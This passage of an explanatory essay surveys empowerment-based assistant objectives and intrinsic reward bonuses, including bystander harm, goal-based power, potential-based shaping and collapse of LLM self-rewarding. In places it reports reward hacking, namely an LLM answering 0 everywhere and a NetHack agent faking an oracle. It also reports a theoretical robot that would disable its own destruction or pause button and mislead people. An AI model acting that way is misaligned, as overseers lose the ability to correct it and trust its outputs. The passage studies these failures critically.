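Suppose the clerk has a gift voucher that is valid in eight shops. The voucher gives the clerk 3 bits of choice, which are gone once the clerk spends it on a concert ticket. A robot that counts the clerk's options at every later step therefore has a reason to prevent the purchase. Cannell accepts that empowerment favours saving over spending, and that it approximates only the long-term part of what people value. For the short-term part, Cannell would add a learned model of human values, which should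 be easier to build than a model of everything people want. This is a substantial concession, because the AI now has to learn some values and someone has to decide how many lost options a concert is worth.

In another case from the same exchange, an AI could spend a day either earning money for someone or persuading that person to care only about power. Either could leave the person more powerful. Cannell replies that an AI far more capable than people would empower the person more by earning the money. That may well be true, but the reward doesn't penalize the persuasion, so the person is safe from it only as long as earning money works better.

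### Effective empowerment

Channel capacity is a maximum over every way a person might act, including ways nobody would. Most of the assistants below instead use *effective empowerment*, which drops the maximum. It is the mutual information *I*(*A*; *S*⁺) between the person's action *A* and a later state *S*⁺ when the person and the assistant both follow their actual policies.

Suppose the clerk can leave the building by the front door or the back door. The channel capacity is 1 bit whatever the clerk's habits are. If the clerk uses the front door nine times in ten, the effective empowerment is 0.47 bits, and if the clerk always uses it, the effective empowerment is 0.

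An assistant can estimate people's effective empowerment by watching them, without working out what they could do at their best, but the result depends on their habits. If the clerk always leaves by the front door, the robot can stack parcels against the back door without lowering the clerk's effective empowerment, even though the clerk would need that door in a fire.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to estimate effective empowerment from camera-like images. As in Massari and colleagues' approximation, the reward is how much knowing an action improves a prediction, but here the action is the person's and the predicted state may be many steps ahead. The assistant maximises the discounted sum of these rewards, so it has a reason to do things now that will give the person more influence later.

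They also proved that, with a long enough horizon, the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times the average reward the person obtains. High empowerment therefore guarantees some reward. The proof assumes that the person pursues goals with some random error, that every state is reachable, and that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The guarantee covers the average over those goals, so a person with one particular goal is guaranteed nothing. It is also only a lower limit, so an assistant could raise the guaranteed reward from 3 to 4 while the actual reward fell from 10 to 6.

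### Helping without inferring goals

Du and colleagues estimated a person's empowerment by simulating random moves and measuring how widely the end states spread out. In their test, a simulated person walks to a goal in a grid while the assistant moves blocks around. With two blocks, the newer method of Myers and colleagues did about as well as the older one but learned more slowly. When they repeated the test on harder versions with five, seven and ten blocks, the newer method earned much more reward, and the older one did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

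A second test used the cooking game *Overcooked*, in which the assistant passes ingredients and dishes to a simulated cook who imitates recorded human play. These are the average scores:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Guessing the cook's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
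| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment scored highest in all three kitchens, although the assistant never received the game's score. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it learned to wait until the cook put an onion in an empty pot, and then to add another. It followed the cook's lead even though a different pot was nearly full and filling that one might have been quicker. No real person took part in either test.

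Du and colleagues also found a failure in a simulated moon landing, where their assistant shared the controls with a pilot. When they gave the pilot's empowerment too much weight, the assistant overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air can move in more directions than one on the ground. Cannell attributes this to the game's short horizon. If fuel were limited and the crew had years of work ahead on the surface, landing would give them more options than hovering.

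An experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues supports this reply. Their assistant maximised the number of places that another agent could reach. When it looked only a few steps ahead, it blocked the other agent from entering a narrow tunnel. When it looked further ahead, it moved aside, and the other agent reached the reward at the far end.

A longer horizon does not help when a person really does lose options and accepts the loss. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer choices of where to go on holiday. They consider this kind of conflict perhaps the main risk of their method.

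### Coding assistants that stop at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often suggest a long block that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. The team wanted an assistant that completes the obvious part and stops where the programmer has a decision to make.

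The training data were 4,138 programming problems, each with one attempted solution by a language model that stood in for a human. The method cuts each solution at a random point. A second language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of text after the cut, and these probabilities are multiplied. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation for which this product stays above a threshold, and then to stop.

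If each piece of text has a probability of 95%, a threshold of 80% allows four pieces, because 0.95⁴ is about 0.81. A threshold of 6.25% allows 54. The team used the 80% threshold in simulations and the 6.25% threshold with people.

When the next piece of text is easy to predict, typing it conveys little information about the future, so the programmer has little effective empowerment at that moment. But the difficulty of predicting the text only sets an upper limit on empowerment, because a choice that is hard to predict, such as a variable's name, may make no difference to what the program does.

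In simulations, another language model played the programmer on 554 problems. Its success rate was on average 192% higher with assistants trained on the empowerment objective than with one kind of conventionally trained assistant. The team then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant was trained on the empowerment objective, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to short suggestions.

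| Measure | Empowerment assistant | Comparison assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

These differences in preference, acceptance and deletion are probably not due to chance. A smaller majority, 61%, found the empowerment assistant's suggestions more relevant, but that result could be due to chance. The study is the best evidence so far that real people like working with such an assistant. It does not show that empowerment is the reason, because the assistant also interrupted less often and suggested less text each time. Comparing it with an assistant trained in some other way to stop when unsure would help to separate the two explanations.

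### What happens to bystanders

Each of these assistants serves one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) examines how such an assistant affects someone else in the same room. The experiment places a user, a bystander and an assistant in a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each take the shortest path to a goal, and a new goal appears when they reach it. The assistant is trained only to help the user.

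To measure the effect on the bystander, the team adds up the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode, with later steps discounted. They do this for both the trained assistant and a reference assistant that acts at random in the same grid. If the total is lower with the trained assistant, that assistant has disempowered the bystander.

They also prove a condition under which the bystander must end up worse off. Some of the assistant's actions raise the user's long-run empowerment and lower the bystander's. Suppose the trained assistant takes ten more of these actions than the reference assistant does, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits. Together, the ten actions lower it by at least 2 bits. If everything else the trained assistant does differently raises it by at most 1.5 bits, the bystander has a net loss of at least 0.5 bits. The theorem does little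 more than add up these gains and losses, and it does not predict how often the losses will be larger.

The team generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. They also trained assistants on a second objective, inferring the user's goal and helping the user reach it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
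|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The paper's headline range of 27% to 96% therefore covers both objectives. For assistants that maximise empowerment, the range is 27% to 56%.

More capable assistants did not always do more harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant able to move any box has more ways to help the user, so it gets in the bystander's way less often. The ability to freeze the bystander greatly increased harm only for the assistant that infers the user's goal. In their explanation, this assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference with that goal and stops them. The empowerment assistant already expects the bystander to move at random, so it has less to gain from freezing the bystander.

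Assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it did not help the user.

The definition behind these rates counts any loss, however small, so we would expect a rate near 50% if gains and losses were equally common. The trained assistant is also compared with a random one, which presumably freezes people now and then when it has that power, making it easier for the trained assistant to look harmless. The software uses a simplified estimate of empowerment, moving everyone, including the assistant, at random for three steps. This estimate can reflect a bad layout that the assistant has built, but not that the assistant would keep stepping in front of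 the bystander.

The bystander's losses are unsurprising because the reward leaves the bystander out. The obvious repair is to reward the assistant for the sum of the two people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment assistant had harmed the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached goals less often. The sum also weights both people equally, which is only one possible choice, and the assistant would have to know what actions every bystander can take.

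### Counting goals a person could reach

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham redesigned the quantity itself. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start from a list of goals that a person might have. For each goal *g*, the robot estimates *V*(*g*), the probability that the person would reach it if they tried. The person's power, in bits, is

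log₂ of the sum over all goals of *V*(*g*)^ζ.

A value of ζ above 1 favours reliable options, and ζ is usually set to 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes then has a sum of 1² + 1² = 2, which gives 1 bit. If the choice is between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1, which gives 0 bits.

This improves on plain empowerment by measuring whether people can get particular things and by allowing for human error. Suppose the clerk faces a panel of buttons that each fulfil a different goal, and is 7.4 times as likely to press the intended button as any one of the others.

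| Buttons | Chance of pressing the right one | Plain empowerment | Goal-based power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.00 bits | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 2.58 bits | 1.09 bits |
| 100 | 7% | 6.64 bits | −1.05 bits |

A robot that maximises plain empowerment would install as many buttons as it could, while one that maximises goal-based power would stop at about six.

The robot also optimises softly, choosing better actions more often than worse ones instead of always taking the best, because the formula may leave out something important about power. In the paper's one experiment, a simulated person stood behind a locked door in a small grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The grid contained only one person, so the experiment could not test how the robot treats several people.

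*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) lists conditions that a fair measure of human power should meet, such as counting any transfer of power from a stronger person to a weaker one as an improvement, and proves which formulas satisfy them. The robot tries to minimize a total penalty, to which each person adds 2^(−ξ × their power), where ξ is positive. A powerful person adds almost nothing to the total, so the robot gains most by helping the weak. This addresses the bystander problem because the total includes everyone.

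How well the objective protects an individual depends on ξ. With ξ = 1, a person with 1 bit of power adds a penalty of 0.5, a person with no choices left adds 1, and a person with unlimited power adds 0. If two people start with 1 bit each, the robot gains nothing by disempowering one completely and giving the other unlimited power, because the total penalty stays at 1. With three people, it can lower the total from 1.5 to 1 by disempowering one and giving the other two unlimited power. To rule out such a trade when a million others could gain, ξ would have to be about 20.

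The paper contains no experiments but works out what the robot would do in simple situations. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and discounts each step of delay by 1%. If the robot obeys an order at once, the person's score for getting what they want is 0.89. Asking for confirmation once raises it to 0.96, and asking twice lowers it slightly. The robot would therefore ask once and then obey, whereas a robot that maximised plain empowerment would have no reason to ask.

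Some of the predicted behavior is less welcome. The robot would usually disable a button that destroys it, because pressing the button would permanently deprive people of its help. It would normally leave a pause button working, unless people were likely to press it too often or relied heavily on the robot. It might also mislead people about one another when accurate beliefs would lead them into a conflict that left everyone with less power.

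Both papers assume that the robot has a good model of the world, a suitable list of possible goals and a realistic model of how people behave when they pursue each one. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in these could lead the robot to overestimate what people can do.

### Influence without attainment

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, relate the original measure to the goal-based one through a third quantity, goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. They prove that a person who can reliably reach their goals must have at least a certain amount of goal revelation, and that empowerment is always at least as large as goal revelation. However, high empowerment does not imply that a person can reliably reach their goals.

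In one example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A helpful robot lets the person reach any of them. A second robot blocks all four goals but connects a panel of seven switches. At each step, the person can flip one switch or none.

| Robot | Possible sequences of events | Person's empowerment | Goals within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 13 | 3.70 bits | 4 |
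| Switches only | 512 | 9.00 bits | 0 |

A robot that maximised empowerment would choose the switches. It would make the same choice if we counted only the possible end states instead of whole sequences, because the switches would give 6 bits and the other option 2.32.

Goal revelation has a different weakness. Suppose two buttons each bring about the intended goal 90% of the time, and someone secretly swaps the wires. An observer who knows about the swap can still infer the person's goal from the outcome just as well, but the person now never gets it. The swap doesn't change empowerment either, because its formula ignores which outcome is which. The person could learn to press the other button, but not if the wiring were too complicated to work out. One of Cannell's critics had imagined such a case, in which a device encrypts everything a person does and uses the result to decide the fate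 of the universe, giving the person enormous influence but no way to use it.

Such cases are extreme, so the team also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. The state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation 57.8% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. The state with the most goal revelation also scored highest on the guarantee from goal-based power 41.8% of the time. The measures therefore agree fairly well in environments that are not designed to make them disagree. But every outcome in these environments was a possible goal, which rules out useless switches.

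The paper shows that, of the three quantities, only the ability to reach goals guarantees the other two. Its main theorem assumes a fixed list of equally likely goals, where no sequence of events can satisfy more than one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the three is a safe objective by itself.

### A better proxy

Goal-based power is a better proxy than plain empowerment for what people want, but still a proxy. Heitzig and Potham require it to treat all the goals on its list alike, so a person's power depends on how many goals they can reach and how reliably, not on which ones. If the list contains one goal of being free from pain and ten about the colour of the office walls, the robot could take away the pain relief, add two new colours of paint and count this as a gain. Byrnes's objection therefore still applies. The designer could give freedom from pain more weight,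 but that would write human values into the reward, which the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary. Heitzig and Potham also mention a middle course, in which the robot gradually learns people's actual goals.

Goal-based power is a better fit if the designer wants people to keep control over their future, because it comes close to measuring that. But a robot that disables its own pause button because people depend on it too much scores well on this measure even though it has taken a decision away from them. The measure's designers also expect their formula to miss parts of what power means, so they chose soft optimisation, a precaution for using a proxy.

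Heitzig and Potham mention a more modest use, in which the robot could pursue some other objective on condition that human power does not fall, though this condition may not always be possible to meet. A mail robot under this rule would deliver letters to get its task reward, and the measure of power would only be needed to keep it from locking people in.

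## Adding an intrinsic reward to a task reward

Designers add most intrinsic rewards to the task reward as a bonus, so the agent learns to maximise the sum. They need to know whether the best policy for the sum is still the best policy for the task.

### When a distraction wins

Suppose the mail robot can deliver a letter every 10 steps and earns 1 for each delivery. It can instead stand in front of a distraction and get a bonus of 1 at every step, multiplied by a weight *b* that the designer chooses. Delivering letters earns an average of 0.1 per step and the distraction earns *b*, so the robot earns more from the distraction once *b* exceeds 0.1. Discounting lowers this threshold, because the first delivery takes 10 steps while the bonus starts at once. With a discount factor of 0.9, all future deliveries are worth a total of about 0.59 and the distraction is worth 10*b*, so the threshold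 is about 0.06.

Without discounting, the threshold equals the highest rate at which the robot could earn its task reward, and the designer rarely knows that rate before a robot has learned the job. A weight of 0.05 is harmless in this example, but in a building where each delivery takes 100 steps, the same weight makes the distraction yield five times as much reward per step as delivering letters. Designers mostly want a bonus for tasks with rare rewards, where the threshold is lowest.

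A bonus that shrinks with each visit is safer. If the *n*th visit to the distraction earns *b*/√*n*, the first *n* visits earn about 2*b*√*n* in total, or 2*b*/√*n* on average, which falls towards zero. Whatever the weight, the letters become the better choice once *b*/√*n* drops to 0.1. This takes 100*b*² visits, which is 100 steps if *b* is 1 and 10,000 if *b* is 10.

But this calculation treats the distraction as a single state. If the distraction is a display that shows 1,000 different pictures equally often, each picture has its own count, and the robot stays 1,000 times as long. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses an agent with this kind of bonus that can either inspect its world or keep a display running. Inspection leaves the agent with at most two different observations to collect, while the display offers more. Over 64 or more steps, every policy that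 maximises the bonus skips the inspection. If the display never repeats a picture, the bonus never shrinks, which is the noisy-television problem again.

### A bonus that cancels out

Potential-based shaping, the remedy for the circling bicycle, avoids the threshold altogether. The designer's fixed score for a state *s* is called its potential, φ(*s*), and a move from *s* to *s*′ earns an extra γφ(*s*′) − φ(*s*). Along a path through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the discounted extras add up to

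[γφ(*s*₁) − φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γφ(*s*₂) − φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γφ(*s*₃) − φ(*s*₂)] + …

The term γφ(*s*₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. After *N* steps, only γᴺφ(*s*_N) − φ(*s*₀) is left. If the potential is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term goes to zero as *N* grows, leaving −φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

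If episodes end, the designer has to set the potential of every final state to zero. Otherwise the term γᴺφ(*s*_N) remains and rewards the agent for finishing in a state with high potential. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in some environment.

A curiosity reward is not potential-based. A potential gives each state one fixed number, but the curiosity reward for pressing a key depends on how often the robot has pressed it before. If the robot walks through three unfamiliar rooms and returns to where it started, it also keeps all the curiosity reward from the trip, while a potential-based bonus without discounting would add up to zero.

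### Counting what the agent knows

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) extends the theory by including the agent's history, everything it has observed so far, in the state. A learning algorithm is then a kind of policy, because it chooses the next action based on the current situation and the history. The best such policy explores exactly as much as is worthwhile, given how likely each possible environment is.

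One example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating gives a reward of 21 per step. Crawling to a nearby bush gives a reward of −5. There is a one in ten chance that the bush provides 150 per step, and otherwise it provides nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 420, while going to the bush and returning if it is empty is worth 600. But many common algorithms in effect compare fixed plans, and going to the bush and staying there is worth only 280 on average. Such an algorithm keeps the caterpillar on the weed because it ignores that the caterpillar can decide whether to stay after seeing the bush. A bonus for visiting the bush can correct this.

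Lidayan and colleagues divide the value of a situation into two parts. The *value of opportunity* is the reward the best algorithm could expect from the agent's current state using only the knowledge available at the start. The *value of information* is what the agent's history adds to this. For the mail robot, a square next to the office has a high value of opportunity. Searching three corridors and finding them empty has some value of information, because fewer places are left to search. Random pictures and a million serial numbers in the basement have none, because they don't help the robot earn its task reward.

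Curiosity bonuses stand in for the value of information, and rewards for getting closer to a goal stand in for the value of opportunity. Lidayan and colleagues place empowerment partly in each group. It rewards an agent for having many different actions to try and discourages states where those actions stop having predictable effects. Any of these bonuses misleads the agent when the bonus poorly approximates the value it stands in for.

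The potential can now depend on the whole history *h*, so the bonus for a step is γφ(*h*′) − φ(*h*). The first theorem shows that such a bonus never changes which learning algorithm is best, and that no other form of bonus guarantees this. The guarantee follows from the same cancellation as before. The result applies to meta-learning, where an outer training process searches for a good learning algorithm. In one test, an inner agent had 10 pulls on two levers that paid out with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, in an unknown order. The bonus was based on how often the agent had pulled the first lever that paid out. When this count was used as a potential, the outer process found a good strategy sooner. Adding it directly to the reward produced an agent that stuck with that lever too long, even if it was the bad one.

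In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy for single episodes, but its history carries over from one episode to the next, so the designer cannot simply reset the potential to zero. The leftover term at the end of an episode then depends on what the agent did. The second theorem therefore also requires that the potential have an upper limit and never fall during training. Under these conditions, the potential must eventually almost stop rising, although the theorem does not give a time by which this happens. From then on, no policy can gain more than a tiny amount from the bonus, so a policy that is best for the sum of the task reward and the bonus is also very nearly best for the task.

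### Levers and a car in a valley

The simplest test of the second theorem has 100 levers, one of which gives a task reward of 10 at every pull. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried. With γ = 0.9, an agent that has tried 50 levers gets a bonus of 0.9 × 50 − 50 = −5 for pulling an old lever and 0.9 × 51 − 50 = −4.1 for pulling a new one, so the bonus is 0.9 higher for new levers. Once the agent has tried all 100, every pull has the same bonus of −10, and only the task reward distinguishes the levers. Over 32 runs, agents with this bonus tried more levers than agents without it, and still settled on the lever that gave the task reward.

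Lidayan and colleagues gave other agents a bonus of ten times the entropy of their last 10 pulls. An agent whose last 10 pulls were all on different levers gets a bonus of at least 23 per step, more than twice the reward from the right lever. These agents kept switching between the right lever and others.

In a task that can end early, an agent could escape the steady −10 by finishing. The proof of the second theorem therefore assumes that all episodes have the same length. If an episode ends early, the designer has to add the bonuses that the remaining steps would have given.

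Mountain Car is such a task. The car loses 1 at every step until it reaches a flag on a hill, for at most 200 steps, and it has to back up the opposite slope first to gain momentum. Lidayan and colleagues tried three bonuses, with ten runs for each:

- **Distance from the valley floor.** The car climbed higher early in training, but then learned to avoid the flag.
- **The same distance as an ordinary potential.** The best policy stayed the same, but the bonus did not help the car learn. This may be because the car had to give back reward whenever it rolled downhill.
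- **A smoothed record of the greatest distance so far, used as a potential.** The car learned to reach the flag sooner than without a bonus.

The first result also comes from crossing a threshold. The bonus was four times the car's distance from the lowest point, so a car that averages more than 0.25 units away earns a bonus of over 1 per step, which exceeds the 1 it loses. It therefore gains from every extra step, and reaching the flag would end that gain. The researchers acknowledge that the same bonus could have been harmless with a smaller multiplier. The third bonus has no such threshold because a record distance never decreases and the valley's width limits how large it can get.

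### Repairing curiosity

Prediction error fails the conditions of the second theorem because it rises when the robot faces a random screen and falls when it looks away. Lidayan and colleagues therefore split curiosity into two potentials. The first is a frozen model's error on the current state, and it depends only on that state. The robot gains this potential when it enters an unfamiliar place and loses it when it leaves. The second is the best accuracy that the robot's learned model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples, which random pictures cannot keep improving. The designer can occasionally update the frozen model and replace the examples, but only between episodes.

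They tested this on a row of eight states, with a television near the start and the only task reward at the far end. When ordinary curiosity had a high enough weight, the agent reliably ended up watching television. With the repaired version, it found the reward sooner than an agent without a bonus and kept collecting it. However, the researchers set the frozen model's errors by hand to 0 at the start, 1 in the next three states and 3 in the last four. This potential already drew the agent away from the start and into the half of the row with the reward, so the test is better evidence that the repair is safe than that it helps the agent explore.

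The PBIM method also turns intrinsic rewards into potential-based form, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it among the methods with a formal guarantee. PBIM adjusts the reward at the last step of each episode to cancel all the intrinsic reward the agent earned earlier. Lidayan and colleagues object that information shouldn't be treated this way, because it is still useful after the episode ends.

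### Fading and constraints

A simpler approach is to reduce the weight *b* during training, as some researchers would do with curiosity in advanced systems. In the example at the start of this section, delivering letters becomes the best policy again once *b* falls below 0.1. But the robot still has to change its behavior, and if it has not found the office by the time the bonus runs out, it has no incentive to look for it.

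Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, compared several schedules while training a small language model to solve mathematics problems. The model earned a reward for correct answers and a bonus for answers it considered improbable. These are its average scores on four sets of test problems:

| Weight of the bonus | Average score |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2 |
| Constant | 48.2 |
| Gradual fall in a straight line | 48.7 |
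| Gradual fall along a cosine curve | 49.7 |
| High at first, then an abrupt drop | 50.6 |

The constant bonus did not improve performance on average. The abrupt drop did best, and Dai and colleagues think this is because it keeps exploration strong for longer before letting the model settle. They report a single score for each schedule, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Constrained optimisation sets a minimum for the task reward instead of choosing a weight. The agent maximises the bonus, but only among policies that reach the minimum. If the minimum is 0.09 per step, the mail robot can spend at most a tenth of its time at the distraction, however large the bonus is. Training software can enforce this by raising the weight on the task reward whenever the robot falls short. The minimum is hard to choose. If the best robot so far has only used the pigeonhole, a minimum based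 on its results protects pigeonhole deliveries but does not require deliveries to the office.

None of these methods guarantees that the agent learns the best policy or behaves safely while learning. They also don't correct errors in the task reward. The boat that circles for points would still circle with a potential-based bonus because, by the theorem, the bonus doesn't change which policy maximises the score.

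### Misalignment by composition

A bonus can even help an agent exploit such an error. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) trained agents on *NetHack*, a game in which the player explores a dungeon that is different every time. The game displays short messages such as "The door opens." *Motif* had the language model Llama 2 choose the better message from many pairs, and trained a reward model to predict its choices. The agent's reward for a message shrinks each time it reappears in the same game. The paper calls this an intrinsic reward, although it comes from Llama 2's knowledge of people and games and not from the agent's own experience.

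An agent trained on the intrinsic reward alone scored higher in the game than an agent trained on the score, and an agent trained on both scored higher still. The agent trained without the score also lived longer and killed more monsters, while the one trained only on the score rushed down into danger.

In the hardest task, the agent earned a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Agents trained on both rewards succeeded in about 30% of games, on a task where nobody had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. But when the researchers looked at how the agent played, they saw that it hardly ever left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, then killed and ate the mould, which made the agent hallucinate. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters. The agent then stayed near a monster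 without attacking until the monster looked like the oracle, and the software counted this as success.

An agent trained on the task reward alone did not find this trick. Klissarov and colleagues call the phenomenon "misalignment by composition", because each reward alone leads to aligned behaviour but the two together do not. However, the task reward gives 50 for a hallucinated oracle with or without the bonus, so by the first section's test the task reward was already outer-misaligned. The bonus gave the agent the survival skills it needed to reach the exploit, much as a larger network did for the agents in the traffic experiments. When the task accepted only a real oracle, the agent still did well, though it succeeded less often.

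The exploit also depended on the exact wording of the instructions to Llama 2. When the researchers reworded them with almost no change in meaning, the new agent went down the dungeon and looked for the oracle as intended. Nobody reading the two versions could have predicted which one would lead to hallucination.

### Language models that mark their own answers

When nobody has the correct answers to a set of problems, a language model can compute its own reward. In majority voting, the model answers each problem several times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. Other methods reward the model for confidence, that is, for assigning high probabilities to the text it writes. These rewards replace the task reward instead of adding to it.

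He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show why majority voting works at first and then fails. Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that agree with the majority. If each round of training ran to its optimum, the new share would be

*p*e^(1/β) / (*p*e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*),

where β sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. With β = 1, a share of 40% would grow to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training moves only part of the way each time, but in the same direction. The formula does not depend on whether the majority answer is correct. He and colleagues prove that the share approaches 100%, as long as the same answer stays in the majority and its share keeps rising. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had derived a similar result.

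The researchers trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters, small by current standards, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. For a while, training on majority votes matched or beat training on the correct answers. Then accuracy fell while the model's reward for agreeing with itself kept rising. Nearly every setting they tried ended this way, and the most stable one lasted about 1,000 training steps.

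*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of a possible end state. A model had to work out how much sugar to dissolve in water and how fast a wheel could turn. Its reasoning reached the right result both times, 68.4 grams for the sugar and a correct formula for the wheel, but it gave 0 as its final answer to both. All its other attempts also ended in 0, so it earned the full reward under majority voting. No behaviour can earn more, so this is a clear case of outer misalignment.

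Confidence rewards led to other exploits. One reward multiplies the probabilities of every token in an answer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer gets a reward of 0.35 and a hundred-token answer gets 0.00003, so the model learned to write very short answers. Rewards that average the model's certainty over an answer removed the advantage of short answers, but the model then learned to repeat predictable phrases.

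### What causes the collapse

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that training stayed stable when researchers masked wrong majority answers, and concludes that these answers are the primary cause of instability. He et al. also found that the model rarely corrects itself. They trained it on 25 problems, one at a time, using a confidence reward. Its main answer switched between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, training only increased its confidence in its first answer.

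But wrong majority answers are not enough to cause a collapse. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems where almost all the majority answers were wrong, and it still improved on other tests. Over 600 training steps, sets of up to 128 problems caused no collapse, while sets of 512 or more consistently did. He and colleagues therefore consider the method reasonably safe for adapting a model to a small set of test problems.

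*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers a possible explanation for both findings. Because one network answers all the problems, training on one problem also shifts its answers to the others. If many of these shifts share a direction, they add up until the model gives the same answer to every problem. In the experiments, removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and putting it back caused collapse. The effect also grew with the number of training problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) similarly examines whether the errors of majority voting have a shared component across a batch of problems.

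A reward based on checking answers may avoid the problem. He and colleagues tested this on arithmetic puzzles, where finding a solution is hard but checking one is easy. The model learned much more from marking its own solutions as right or wrong than from a confidence reward. At first it seemed to exploit its own marking, but the marking then became more accurate again.

### How large a bonus prevents collapse

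A bonus for rare answers can counteract majority voting if it is large enough, and *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) calculates how large. Suppose a model answers a problem eight times, and seven of the answers agree. Each of the seven gets a reward of 1 for being in the majority. Every answer also gets a bonus of *c* times −ln(share of the group giving that answer), where *c* is the bonus's weight. This bonus is 0.13*c* for each of the seven and 2.08*c* for the eighth. The eighth answer gets the higher total reward when 1.95*c* exceeds 1, so *c* must be above about 0.51. For a group of *G* answers in which all but one agree, the threshold for *c* is 1/ln(*G* − 1).

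The threshold also depends on when the designer adds the bonus. GRPO, a common training algorithm, divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. When seven answers out of eight agree, this roughly triples the gap between the majority's reward and the odd answer's. A bonus added after the division therefore has to be about three times as large as one added before it to pull a model back from near collapse.

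Hwang and Hwang tested this on 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong in half of them. Without a bonus, the model collapsed onto one answer in 66% to 79% of the problems they counted. A bonus with a weight of 0.6, applied before the division, reduced this to at most 2%. Applying the same weight after the division made almost no difference.

The bonus prevented collapse but made single answers less accurate. They were right 48.1% of the time after training with plain majority voting but only 36.5% with the bonus, close to the 35.4% before training. However, the bonus raised the share of problems for which at least one of 32 answers was right from 56.1% to 71.0%. This helps only if something can pick out the right answer. A separate scoring model choosing among 32 answers was right 56.9% of the time with the bonus and 52.6% without it, but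 60.3% for the untrained model. Hwang and Hwang also prove that a bonus that treats all answers alike leaves the order of the answers' probabilities unchanged, so it cannot correct a wrong majority.

### Curiosity about correct answers

Curiosity bonuses have a better record when a program checks the answers, but novelty is harder to measure there than in a game. Dai and colleagues first tried counting how often the model had produced similar reasoning, but their software put most of the answers in the same few groups. They switched to the bonus for improbable answers. They worried that a model could earn it by writing improbable nonsense, so they capped the bonus at a fixed fraction of the task reward, which ensures that a wrong answer can never earn a positive total.

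However, the cap does not preserve the best policy. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and the bonus is at most 1/3. A familiar method that is right 95% of the time earns 0.90 on average with no bonus. An unusual method that is right 85% of the time earns 0.70 plus the full bonus, or 1.03, so the model earns more by choosing the less reliable method. Fading out the bonus removes this incentive.

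With the fading bonus, the share of problems from a hard 2024 competition that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 41.9% to 48.5%. Without the bonus, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its correct ones, and the bonus prevented this.

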